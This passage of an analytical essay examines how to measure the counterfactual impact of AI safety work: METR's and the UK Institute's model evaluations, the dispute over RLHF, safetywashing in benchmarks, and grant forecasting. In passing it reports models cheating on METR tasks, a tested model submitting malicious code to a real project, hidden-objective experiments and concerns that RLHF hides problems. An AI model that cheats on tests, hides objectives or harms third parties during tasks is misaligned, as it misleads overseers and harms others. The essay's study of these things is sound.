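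The work also reached lawmakers. METR's president gave written testimony to the Senate in September, and Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the investigators' access to information. But when Representative Casar asked OpenAI for its logs, the company pointed to METR's and Redwood's assessments, among other documents. Casar's office called that insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs. An outside investigation can help lawmakers ask better questions, but a company can also offer it in place of the underlying evidence.

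### Access that companies can withdraw

METR accepts no money from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. It depends on the companies for access, and they have some control over what it publishes. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that METR published in November 2025.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published under different terms. Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, and METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take them largely on trust.

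METR has still criticized companies that give it access. METR (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak survey. Anthropic gave METR extensive access a few months later, so this criticism did not end the relationship. But outsiders can't see whether METR has held back other criticism.

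Reviews like this are also a good place to look for influence. Anthropic's August risk report covers automated research again, so an evaluator could check which of METR's objections Anthropic addressed. METR (2026) had also reviewed two versions, dated three weeks apart, of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, and explained how its reviews differed.

All of this access is voluntary, and a company that dislikes one assessment can refuse the next. If a company can also leave a joint assessment silently, the final report will include only companies that were willing to accept it. METR could show the size of this selection effect by always publishing how many companies it invited and how many left.

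Legal requirements would make evaluators less dependent on developers' goodwill. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028. But a compliance audit may not reveal whether a model is dangerous. And if more outsiders get access, each will find it harder to claim that nobody else would have noticed a problem.

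METR's largest contribution may predate these assessments. It helped develop the idea that companies should commit to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable, and many developers have adopted policies based on it. The Institute can make a related claim, because the British government helped secure safety commitments from 16 companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR had published its case for such policies in September 2023, so it didn't get the idea from the summit. But companies might have written similar policies without METR or the summit. A donor also shouldn't add the two claims together, both for the same reason as with SB 53's sponsors and because the Institute helps fund METR.

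### What the Institute can claim

Ilott and Leung report that the Institute evaluated 16 models in its first year. It also released Inspect, a free testing platform that other governments and some leading developers now use, and provided the secretariat for an international scientific review of AI safety. Inspect's contribution is fairly easy to study, because its users can say what they would have used or built instead.

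Ilott and Leung don't name any release that a company delayed, or any safeguard that it strengthened, because of the Institute's tests. They explain that the tests are not safety certificates and that some results are too sensitive to publish. The public record could therefore understate the Institute's influence on companies, perhaps by a lot.

If safeguards get stronger while the Institute is testing them, it can't claim the whole improvement, because companies have their own safety teams and OpenAI also pays outsiders to report weaknesses. As an invented example, suppose safeguards in an area the Institute tests become ten times as hard to get past, while those in an area it doesn't test become four times as hard. If general progress explains the fourfold improvement, the testing might explain the remaining factor of 2.5.

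Even that estimate could be too high, because companies may work hardest on the areas the Institute considers most dangerous. It could also be too low if companies use what they learn from the tests to improve their other safeguards. A record showing each weakness the Institute reported, whether the company already knew about it, and whether a fix still worked when tested again would be much better evidence.

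The British government already has guidance for this kind of question in the Magenta Book, the Treasury's guide to evaluating government programs. The science department says in its evaluation strategy (DSIT, 2025) that it follows the Magenta Book. It expects to spend roughly 1–10% of a program's budget on evaluation and to list all its evaluations on a public register. It also admits that counterfactuals are hard to estimate in science and technology, where samples are small and benefits are indirect and can take decades.

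*Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* explains how to apply the Magenta Book to the government's own use of AI. It doesn't cover testing AI models, but it says the main principles are the same for any government program. To follow them, the Institute would set out a theory of change, describe what officials and companies would do without its tests, and record this before testing starts. The guidance tells evaluators to consider an experiment first. The Institute could randomly choose which of several similar safeguards to test first and see whether those improved sooner, but it would probably have too few cases for a clear result. Contribution analysis, which the guidance recommends for complex systems, is more realistic.

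### Does confirming a developer's rating add anything?

On 1 December 2026, the Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. With safeguards off, both OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every completed run. The Institute said this supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show that they could break into a well-defended company.

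OpenAI had already given the models its most serious rating, so the test probably did little to change how OpenAI saw them. It could still matter to a government. Suppose OpenAI's rating makes an official 90% sure that a model is dangerous, and the Institute's result raises this to 99%. The result would change the official's decision if they need to be 95% sure before restricting access or warning companies, but not if they would act at 80%.

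Independent tests may also discourage developers from understating risks, since they know that someone could contradict them. If this works well, evaluators and developers will nearly always agree, and the tests will look redundant. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show whether an evaluator is useful.

Confirming a low risk rating is probably more valuable than confirming a high one. A company usually gains more by understating a model's risk than by overstating it, although a frightening rating can be good publicity. An evaluator with limited time should usually test models whose developers say the risk is low, unless a government needs the details of a known danger to prepare for it.

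### When information does harm

METR's best-known work is a graph of AI models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a range from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. The first version of the graph, published in March 2025, showed time horizons growing exponentially.

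Some people in AI safety argue that the graph increases risk because investors and AI companies get more use out of it than the public does. In January 2026, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's work to argue that long-running agents were the exponential trend to bet on. Critics also compare the graph to Moore's law, which predicted steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip and became a target that chipmakers felt they had to meet.

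The trend existed before METR published it, so the graph can't have caused the early progress, though it may have sped up later progress. A better reason to doubt that it did is that investors already had other evidence, including company revenues and many other tests. The graph has also helped governments and safety researchers plan. And METR has published results that would discourage investors. In a randomized trial in 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, even though they thought the tools were making them faster. Reuters and other major outlets covered the trial.

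The effect could be too small to detect and still matter. Suppose investors put $500 billion a year into AI, and the graph increases this by 0.1%. That would be $500 million, about seven times the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months of 2026. The two sums aren't directly comparable, since a dollar of investment doesn't necessarily add as much risk as a dollar of good evaluation removes. But an impact estimate should still include the graph's side effects. Investors' dated memos, and interviews about what they would have relied on without the graph, would help to estimate these effects.

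METR can reduce the harm by making its results harder to misread. eWeek (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The higher figure was beyond the range in which METR trusts its test, but it would look impressive in a pitch to investors. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that require judgment, including designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful.

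Tests can also risk harm directly. During a July 2026 test by the Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The Institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no harm resulted.

### Keeping a decision log

Most of the uncertainty about METR's and the Institute's contributions comes from not knowing what developers and officials would have done without them. After a test, people may misremember their plans or have reasons to misrepresent them. An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by asking the decision-maker to fill in part of a log before anyone knows the results. Here is an invented example.

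| Time | Entry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Decision | Whether to let a new model work unsupervised inside the company |
| Before the test | Plan without an outside test | 80% likely to go ahead next week |
| Before the test | Problems already known to staff | Two minor weaknesses in monitoring |
| Before the test | Result that would change the plan | Any serious weakness in monitoring |
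| After the test | Finding | One serious weakness that staff had not listed |
| After the test | Action | The company waits three weeks and fixes it |

Without the test, the company had an 80% chance of going ahead the following week. If staff had a 70% chance of finding the serious weakness by then and would have stopped to fix it, the test reduced the chance of going ahead with that weakness by 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 percentage points. This is a much smaller claim than "our test stopped an unsafe deployment", but it is easier to defend. The log could also include a forecast of what the company would do after each possible result.

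The log has to cover every test, including those that changed nothing. After 50 entries, METR could estimate from the log how often developers act on its findings and use that figure in place of the invented 50%. The Institute could keep a similar log with officials, which would also provide the baseline expected under government guidance.

Companies won't want to publish their plans, but they could give dated entries to an outside reviewer who publishes only the totals. METR has similarly suggested that developers could share thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the evaluations that use them.

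A company could game the log by recording a reckless plan and then taking credit for being responsive. The reviewer could look for this by comparing the company's stated plans with what it did before similar releases that no outsider tested. If filling in the log shows that no result would change the plan, the evaluator should move the test to an earlier decision or spend the time on another model.

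## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: whether an alignment team's work helped

Alignment researchers can change how companies build AI without persuading officials or legislators. But a technique that makes models behave better can also make them more profitable, so an alignment team has to ask whether its work reduced risk at all. The example people in AI safety have argued about most is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

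In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second predicts people will prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, and OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

### Christiano's defense

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers can't make much progress on hard alignment problems until they have tried simple solutions. Few people will worry about how RLHF might fail if nobody has built it. He added that more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need many of the same parts as RLHF.

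Christiano made a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He put himself among the 100 people who had done the most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten.

He thought this harm was small partly because companies would have adopted RLHF, or something that worked as well, once it mattered commercially. He also thought holding back useful techniques would only delay investment, which would then rise more abruptly when people noticed what AI could do. In his view, this abrupt rise would cancel most of the benefit of slowing down.

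### The case that it sped up commercial AI

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with at least half of that effect.

Christiano first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but Habryka was comparing it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. That made it an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano could accept. They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT's release would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Christiano estimated one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks because he expected the new money to be aimed more directly at general intelligence than most AI investment is.

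They also disagreed about how much ChatGPT owed to RLHF. Christiano thought OpenAI could have done about as well by training the model to imitate good conversations. He attributed ChatGPT's success more to its easy chat interface and to the public not having noticed earlier progress. As evidence, he said that OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which used RLHF, was only modestly better than text-davinci-002, which didn't. But other commenters pointed out that the two models might also have been trained on different data.

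Habryka's best evidence was Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that became notorious in early 2023 for its hostility to users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and Habryka considered the result commercially unviable. Another commenter blamed poor training, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. The objection is fair, but a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot probably cares more about its worst answers than its average ones. Christiano's comparison of the two OpenAI models may therefore understate RLHF's commercial value.

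The dispute was still unresolved in 2026, as Kidd noted. In another discussion that year, one effective altruist thought a stronger charge against the field was that early safety advocates helped interest the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI in building general intelligence. The commenter had not investigated this history. If the charge is right, it could matter far more than RLHF, though it is little help in deciding which research to fund now. Christiano had similarly conceded in 2023 that safety researchers' help in training language models was a more serious charge against them than RLHF.

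### When research arrives early

Research can have a bring-forward effect, just as a fellowship can. Its contribution is then:

contribution = (t × b) + L − (a × h)

Here t is how many months early the work appears, and b is the benefit of having it for one month. L is any lasting effect on what follows, a is how many weeks sooner dangerous AI arrives, and h is the harm from losing each week of preparation.

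Suppose a technique arrives 12 months early, each of those months enables safety research worth 1 unit, and the lasting effect is worth 3 units. The benefit is then 15 units. If each lost week does 5 units of harm, the net effect is positive only if fewer than three weeks are lost.

| Dangerous AI arrives sooner by | Benefit | Harm | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 15 | about 4 | about +11 |
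| 3 weeks | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 4 weeks | 15 | 20 | −5 |
| 8 weeks | 15 | 40 | −25 |

The units are invented, but the delays are based on two people's estimates. Five days is close to Christiano's guess about his own work. Four to eight weeks is half of Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT, because he credits at least half of that delay to RLHF. The two estimates cover different things, so they can't settle whether the work helped, but they show that two well-informed people can disagree by enough to change the sign of the result.

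The benefit is just as uncertain. Christiano said the strongest argument against his impact was that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on models as large as GPT-3. He had expected interesting results from models about a hundredth of the size that proved necessary. If researchers could use only two of the 12 months, the benefit falls to 5 units, and losing more than one week makes the work harmful.

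The argument that RLHF would have appeared anyway reduces the estimated benefit of the team's work as well as the estimated harm. If the head start was half as long as assumed, and both the benefit and the harm halve with it, the net effect keeps the same sign. A commenter argued that work others would have done must be neutral. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that most science and engineering has its effect by making things happen sooner. He is right, but his point applies to the harm as well as the benefit.

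His defense is stronger if the head start shrank over time. In 2017, the team might have been years ahead of companies that had no chatbots to sell. If those companies would have caught up by 2022 anyway, safety researchers got several years of use from RLHF, while ChatGPT came out only slightly sooner than it otherwise would have. Records of when other companies began similar work would help test this.

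The lasting effect could also be negative. Some critics worry that RLHF hides problems by teaching models to avoid behavior that looks bad to raters, even when the alternative is worse but looks fine. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that if it hadn't been developed, companies would have covered up the same problems with cruder fixes.

### How often would someone else have done it?

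Sociologists have long studied discoveries that several people made independently. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them in 1922. Robert Merton and Elinor Barber later examined 264, and Merton argued in 1961 that such "multiples" are the normal pattern in science. In a survey of 1,718 academic scientists that Warren Hagstrom published in 1974, about 62% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once.

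This makes it risky to assume that a discovery would never have happened without its discoverer, but the delay could still have been long. Only about a fifth of Merton and Barber's cases took place within a single year, and about a third spanned a decade or more. A ten-year delay would matter a great deal to anyone who expects transformative AI within a few years.

Lists of multiples also can't provide a base rate, because they leave out discoveries that nobody duplicated. On the other hand, publishing a result usually stops rivals from working on it, so many duplicates never appear. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a better source in structural biology, where scientists deposit their results in a shared database before publication. The deposit dates show which teams were racing to describe the same protein. AI research has no such database, though companies have dated code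 and internal proposals.

The evidence on RLHF is mixed. Brad Knox and Peter Stone had trained software agents on human feedback by 2009 without any connection to AI safety, so the basic idea was already available. Habryka pointed out that no other lab focused on capabilities, except Anthropic, had set up RLHF between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He put the gap at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

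The other examples are not very independent. DeepMind described a chatbot trained with RLHF in September 2022, but Geoffrey Irving, one of its senior researchers, had worked on RLHF with Christiano at OpenAI. Christiano expected that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety. A better test would be to find out when companies whose staff had no ties to the safety community first planned to use human ratings.

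A delay of months or a few years seems more likely than no delay or a permanent one. That range is still wide enough that the team's contribution could be either trivial or important.

### Did the safety community speed up interpretability?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks. In 2026, a skeptic in an exchange among effective altruists argued that companies would have funded this work regardless, because customers don't want a black box. Someone replied that the tools can already detect some misalignment. Another participant pointed out that this didn't address whether the safety community had made the research start earlier or grow faster.

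Starting the field earlier and making it grow faster would look different in the data. Suppose the number of researchers doubles every year. If the safety community started the field two years early, the field will stay four times as large as it would otherwise have been until growth slows. If the community instead raised annual growth from 50% to 100%, the field will be about three times as large after four years, and the gap will keep widening. In either case, the gap could close if companies later hire everyone they need.

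One participant compared how often researchers cite each company's recent interpretability papers with an outside rating of the company's safety practices. Anthropic and Google DeepMind ranked ahead of OpenAI, which was well ahead of the rest. This is some evidence against the skeptic, because all of these companies have customers who would like to understand their models. But a company may get a high safety rating partly because it publishes such papers, and citations don't reflect research it keeps private.

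In one experiment, four teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. However, one of the successful teams was not allowed to use a leading interpretability technique and found the objective by searching the training data. The technique's contribution is what it adds to such a search, which in this case may have been speed.

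Funders could learn more by asking interpretability researchers at several companies who first paid for their work and what they would have studied otherwise. They could also compare interpretability with a similar research area that the safety community ignored. Both methods would give imprecise answers, but they would be more informative than counting papers.

### Why better benchmark scores are weak evidence

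More capable models often do better on safety tests without any work on safety, so an alignment team can't avoid these arguments just by showing that its models do better on such tests.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how often this happens. They combined the results of 12 tests of general ability into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, weighting the tests so that the scores varied as much as possible between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. In this table, a positive correlation means that more capable models tended to look safer.

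| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
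| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The first three correlate with capability about as closely as ordinary capability tests correlate with one another (67.5% on average). Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

MT-Bench is the benchmark most relevant to RLHF, which trains models to give answers people prefer. A company could raise its MT-Bench score just by training a larger model. Some of the best models without chat training beat many chat models.

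An improvement can be real even when the benchmark correlates highly with capability, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more accurate. But the new model would probably have improved without the alignment team's work, so the team can claim only the improvement beyond what capability predicts. Suppose a company's old model scored 65 and its new one scores 78, while other models as capable as the new one average 74. The team can claim about 4 of the 13 points.

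These results describe models from 2024 and earlier. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents, and found that the link between safety scores and capability depends on how the results are scored. On R-Judge, where a model has to spot unsafe behavior in records of what agents did, the main score had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that models correctly recognized had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get a main score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

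Small samples can also mislead. In a sample of seven models, Wang and colleagues seemed to find that those better at recognizing harmless records were more willing to carry out harmful tasks, but the relationship disappeared with 18 models.

Other recent work suggests that capability sometimes makes models less safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks, several of which had early evidence that more capable models misbehave more or are easier to attack. But *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. An alignment team therefore can't apply the same correction for capability to every test.

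Even the choice of grader can change how safe a model appears. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) collected 13 models' answers to the prompts from five benchmarks and graded them with all five benchmarks' methods. For one set of prompts, the benchmark's own method graded 97% of answers unsafe, while another method graded about 12% unsafe. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks across methods, but one finance model's rank varied by nine positions. A team that switched graders between two models could report a large improvement even if the models were equally safe.

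A gain on a benchmark also has an unclear effect on harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied on pass or fail rates, which ignore how serious each failure is. They suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. But sexual requests were so much more common that, by this formula, the model would comply with about 800 times as many of them. (The results they print give a smaller ratio, because two of them don't match the formula.)

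Yu and colleagues also found that 81% of the benchmarks test only risks that researchers had already defined. The failures that worry alignment researchers most may not be on any test. The existing tests also become less useful once companies compete on them (Goodhart's law).

The best way to measure what a team's technique does to a model is to train the same base model with and without it, then have graders evaluate both versions without knowing which is which. To find the team's contribution, an evaluator must also estimate how soon someone else would have invented the technique.

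### When AI does part of the research

AI systems now do enough research to change that estimate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and the figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

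The 26% is Claude's share of the work, so it doesn't measure how much Claude increased output. If staff did as much work as before, total output rose by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. If Claude only took over tasks that staff would otherwise have done, output may not have risen at all.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used the amount of code merged per day, which Anthropic had reported was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. METR later assessed Anthropic's acceleration using confidential evidence from inside the company, and found that much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

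When research speeds up, rivals can reproduce a technique sooner, so an alignment team that assumes the old delay will overstate its contribution. If rivals would once have needed 12 months, they would need about nine at 1.35 times the speed and six at twice the speed.

But each month also contains more research, so having a technique one month early may be worth more, and losing a week of preparation for dangerous AI may do more harm. Which effect is larger depends on whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. If AI is better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making code run faster, it may speed up capabilities research more. A technique that makes AI agents more useful to researchers could then do more harm than RLHF did in 2022, even if the technique itself improves safety.

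AI may also make the counterfactual easier to study. An alignment team could give the problem it solved to a model trained only on material from before the discovery, and count how often the model proposes the same solution. If it does so in 40 of 100 attempts, rivals with similar models would probably have found the solution soon. If it never does, the result is less informative, because human rivals might have had unpublished results or better ideas than the model.

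## Coefficient Giving: forecasting what grants will achieve

A funder has to estimate a team's contribution before the team does the work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has tried to get better at this by having staff write down forecasts and check them later. The practice began in early 2016, according to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*.

Staff who recommend a grant write an internal case for it, with an optional section for predictions. Each prediction has a probability and a date. For example, someone might give a 70% chance that a grantee will have staff in two more European countries by January, or an 80% chance that the funder will want to renew the grant. The person who made the prediction usually decides later whether it came true, and can see a chart comparing their probabilities with the results.

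### How accurate the forecasts were

Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, checked the accuracy of staff forecasts as of March 2022. By then, staff had made 2,850 forecasts, of which 1,345 had come due. They had marked 743 as true or false.

Forecasters are well calibrated if, for instance, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen. Coefficient Giving's staff were reasonably well calibrated except when they were nearly certain. Only slightly more than half of the events they considered at least 90% likely happened, but they made just eight such forecasts.

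Calibration isn't enough, because someone who says "50%" about every coin flip is perfectly calibrated and knows nothing. The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones:

Brier score = average of (probability − result)²

The result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. Coefficient Giving scored 0.217, close to the 0.21 of untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. The score breaks down as

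0.217 = 0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.250 (the score for always saying 50%)

Resolution measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. A resolution of 0.037 is equivalent to sorting events into two equal groups, where 70% of the events in one group happened and 32% in the other. Forecasts with this resolution are useful, but far from perfect. Prieto, who reports that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, wasn't sure that spending longer would be worth it.

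The score leaves out 602 forecasts that had come due. Staff had marked 115 as "not assessed" and hadn't yet scored the other 487, often because they wait until a grant comes up for renewal. Those 487 would need an average score of 0.30, clearly worse than guessing, for the overall score to be no better than chance. Staff also scored their own forecasts, which is a more serious problem. They may have picked easy events to forecast or resolved ambiguous ones in their own favor without meaning to. An investigator who wants a grant approved also has a reason to sound confident.

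GiveWell later did a similar check of 198 of the 660 forecasts it had made between 2021 and 2023. It considered its score reasonable but thought it had a lot to improve.

*Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) gives a smaller example, from Coefficient Giving's first open call for groups that help people into high-impact careers. Staff had estimated a 25% chance of receiving more than 40 applications, and they received 474. A total more than ten times the threshold suggests that staff were far too sure of the rough size of the field, though just passing 40 would not have suggested this, because events with a 25% chance are common.

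The same post estimates that every dollar granted will create about $5,500 of social benefit. At that rate, the $13 million Coefficient Giving awarded would produce about $72 billion in benefit. The post calls these estimates early and uncertain, and unlike a forecast of the number of applications, they can never be checked. The clearer outcome standards Coefficient Giving is considering for career programs would improve the data on what happens after a grant, but wouldn't by themselves show what would have happened without one.

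### Why an accurate forecast doesn't measure impact

*Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (Muehlhauser 2016) states that the funder's decisions depend on judging what will happen if it makes a grant and if it doesn't. The grant's effect is the difference between the two outcomes.

Suppose an investigator thinks a safety bill has a 40% chance of passing with a grant to its sponsor and a 37% chance without one, so the grant's estimated effect is 3 percentage points. If the funder makes the grant, the bill's outcome can be used to score the 40% forecast but not the 37% forecast, because no one will see what would have happened without the grant.

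Three points is also less than a typical forecaster's error. Miscalibration of 0.004 means that staff's predictions typically differed from how often the events happened by about 6 points (the square root of 0.004 is about 0.06). If both forecasts are off by that much and the errors are independent, the difference between them will typically be off by about 9 points, so the investigator can't be confident that the grant helps at all.

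Errors that affect both forecasts equally cancel out. Someone who overrates the bill's chances by 10 points in both cases will still get the 3-point difference right. It therefore makes sense for one person to make both forecasts together and explain the difference between them.

A funder could have an excellent forecasting record without knowing whether its grants matter, because ignoring a grant's effect barely changes the Brier score. If the true chance with the grant is 40%, an investigator who ignores the grant and says 37% worsens their expected score by 0.03², or 0.0009. Measuring a 3-point effect by comparing funded and unfunded bills would take about 4,100 bills in each group, using the same formula as for fellowships.

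One inexpensive improvement would be for Coefficient Giving to forecast what applicants will do if it turns them down, then follow up with those it rejects. Its call for career groups alone produced at least 430 rejections. The results would show whether staff tend to underestimate how much applicants do without its funding. They wouldn't settle what funded projects would have done without a grant, because rejected projects are probably weaker.

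### "If funded" and "because funded"

Funders could also ask outsiders to bet on an outcome in a conditional prediction market, which returns their money if the funder doesn't make the grant. A second market on the same outcome returns their money if the funder does make it. The difference between the two prices seems to give the grant's effect.

Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* explains why it often won't. The decision to fund a project can reveal something about the project. Suppose traders know that half of all applications are strong and half are weak, but only the funder can tell which.

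| Type of project | Chance of success with a grant | Chance of success without one | Share the funder supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 55% | 80% |
| Weak | 20% | 15% | 20% |

A grant raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points for both strong and weak projects. But four-fifths of funded projects are strong, so traders should give a funded project a 52% chance of success and an unfunded one 23%. Treating the difference between these market forecasts as the grant's effect gives 29 points, almost six times the actual effect, even though every trader is perfectly rational.

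Letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily help. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Whichever coin has the higher price gets flipped, and people who bet on the other get a refund. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but traders should pay more for B, because if B turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse, A will be flipped instead, and they will get their money back.

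Someone tried this on the prediction site Manifold, with a rule that B's true nature would be revealed a day before trading closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders pushed B's price to about 90%.

The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed making decisions with such markets, agrees that prices like these are biased. But he argues in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises only when information that affects the decision arrives after traders have set the price. A funder can avoid this by letting insiders trade and by announcing the time of the decision shortly beforehand.

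If Hanson is right, Coefficient Giving's staff are better placed than outside traders. An investigator who has finished studying a grant already knows most of what will determine the decision, and so learns little from the decision itself. The remaining problem is how to check the investigator's second forecast.

### Funding some projects at random

Randomizing solves both problems, because a coin flip reveals nothing about a project and leaves some good candidates without a grant. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, the funder refunds all bets and decides however it likes. If it lands on 20, the bets count and the funder flips a coin to decide on the grant.

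Traders may not bother with bets that usually get refunded. *Replication Markets* (2020), which is about choosing scientific studies to repeat, proposes dividing payouts by the chance that a study is selected, so a bet with a 5% chance of counting would pay 20 times as much. The random selection rule in *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) can heavily favor the options with the best forecasts.

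*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that a lottery means the funder must sometimes choose an option it expects to be worse. The paper proposes scoring forecasters on an observable proxy for the result instead. This avoids the lottery, but the funder then has to trust the proxy.

Randomizing loses little value if the funder does it only among applications it finds hard to rank. Suppose 40 projects near its funding bar each want $250,000 and it can afford 20. If the 20 it would have picked are 10% more valuable than the rest, choosing at random loses just under 5% of the value, or about $230,000 of the $5 million in grants.

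The funder would learn very little from one such round. After ten, it would have 200 funded and 200 unfunded projects, and could measure the average effect of funding on a yes-or-no outcome to within about 10 percentage points. If staff had been predicting an average effect of 20 points and the true effect was 5, the funder would probably find out, but it couldn't detect an average effect of 3 points. Running ten rounds seems reasonable for a funder that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars.

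Unfunded projects that find money elsewhere should stay in the comparison, like near misses who join another fellowship.

### Choosing which outcomes to forecast

A funder also has to decide which outcomes are worth forecasting. Whether a grantee hires two analysts, for example, is easy to check but has little to do with whether AI causes a catastrophe. With funding from Open Philanthropy, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find near-term questions more closely related to that risk.

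For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). They asked each person to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then to name earlier events that would substantially change that estimate. The interviews produced 75 questions. After a quick screening, eight superforecasters and 11 experts rated a smaller set in more detail.

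The ratings measure how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction the answer to a question would remove, on average. Suppose someone puts the risk at 1% and thinks a certain event has a 10% chance of happening. If the event would raise their estimate to 5%, learning that it won't happen must lower the estimate to about 0.56%, so that the average stays at 1%. Learning whether it happens would remove about 9% of their uncertainty. If the event would raise the estimate to 50% but had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, learning whether it happens would remove about 0.3%.

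| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2030, pathogens that could cause extinction are feasible | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2050, developers have to disable an AI that seeks power, at a cost of over $5 million | 1.59% | 3.00% |
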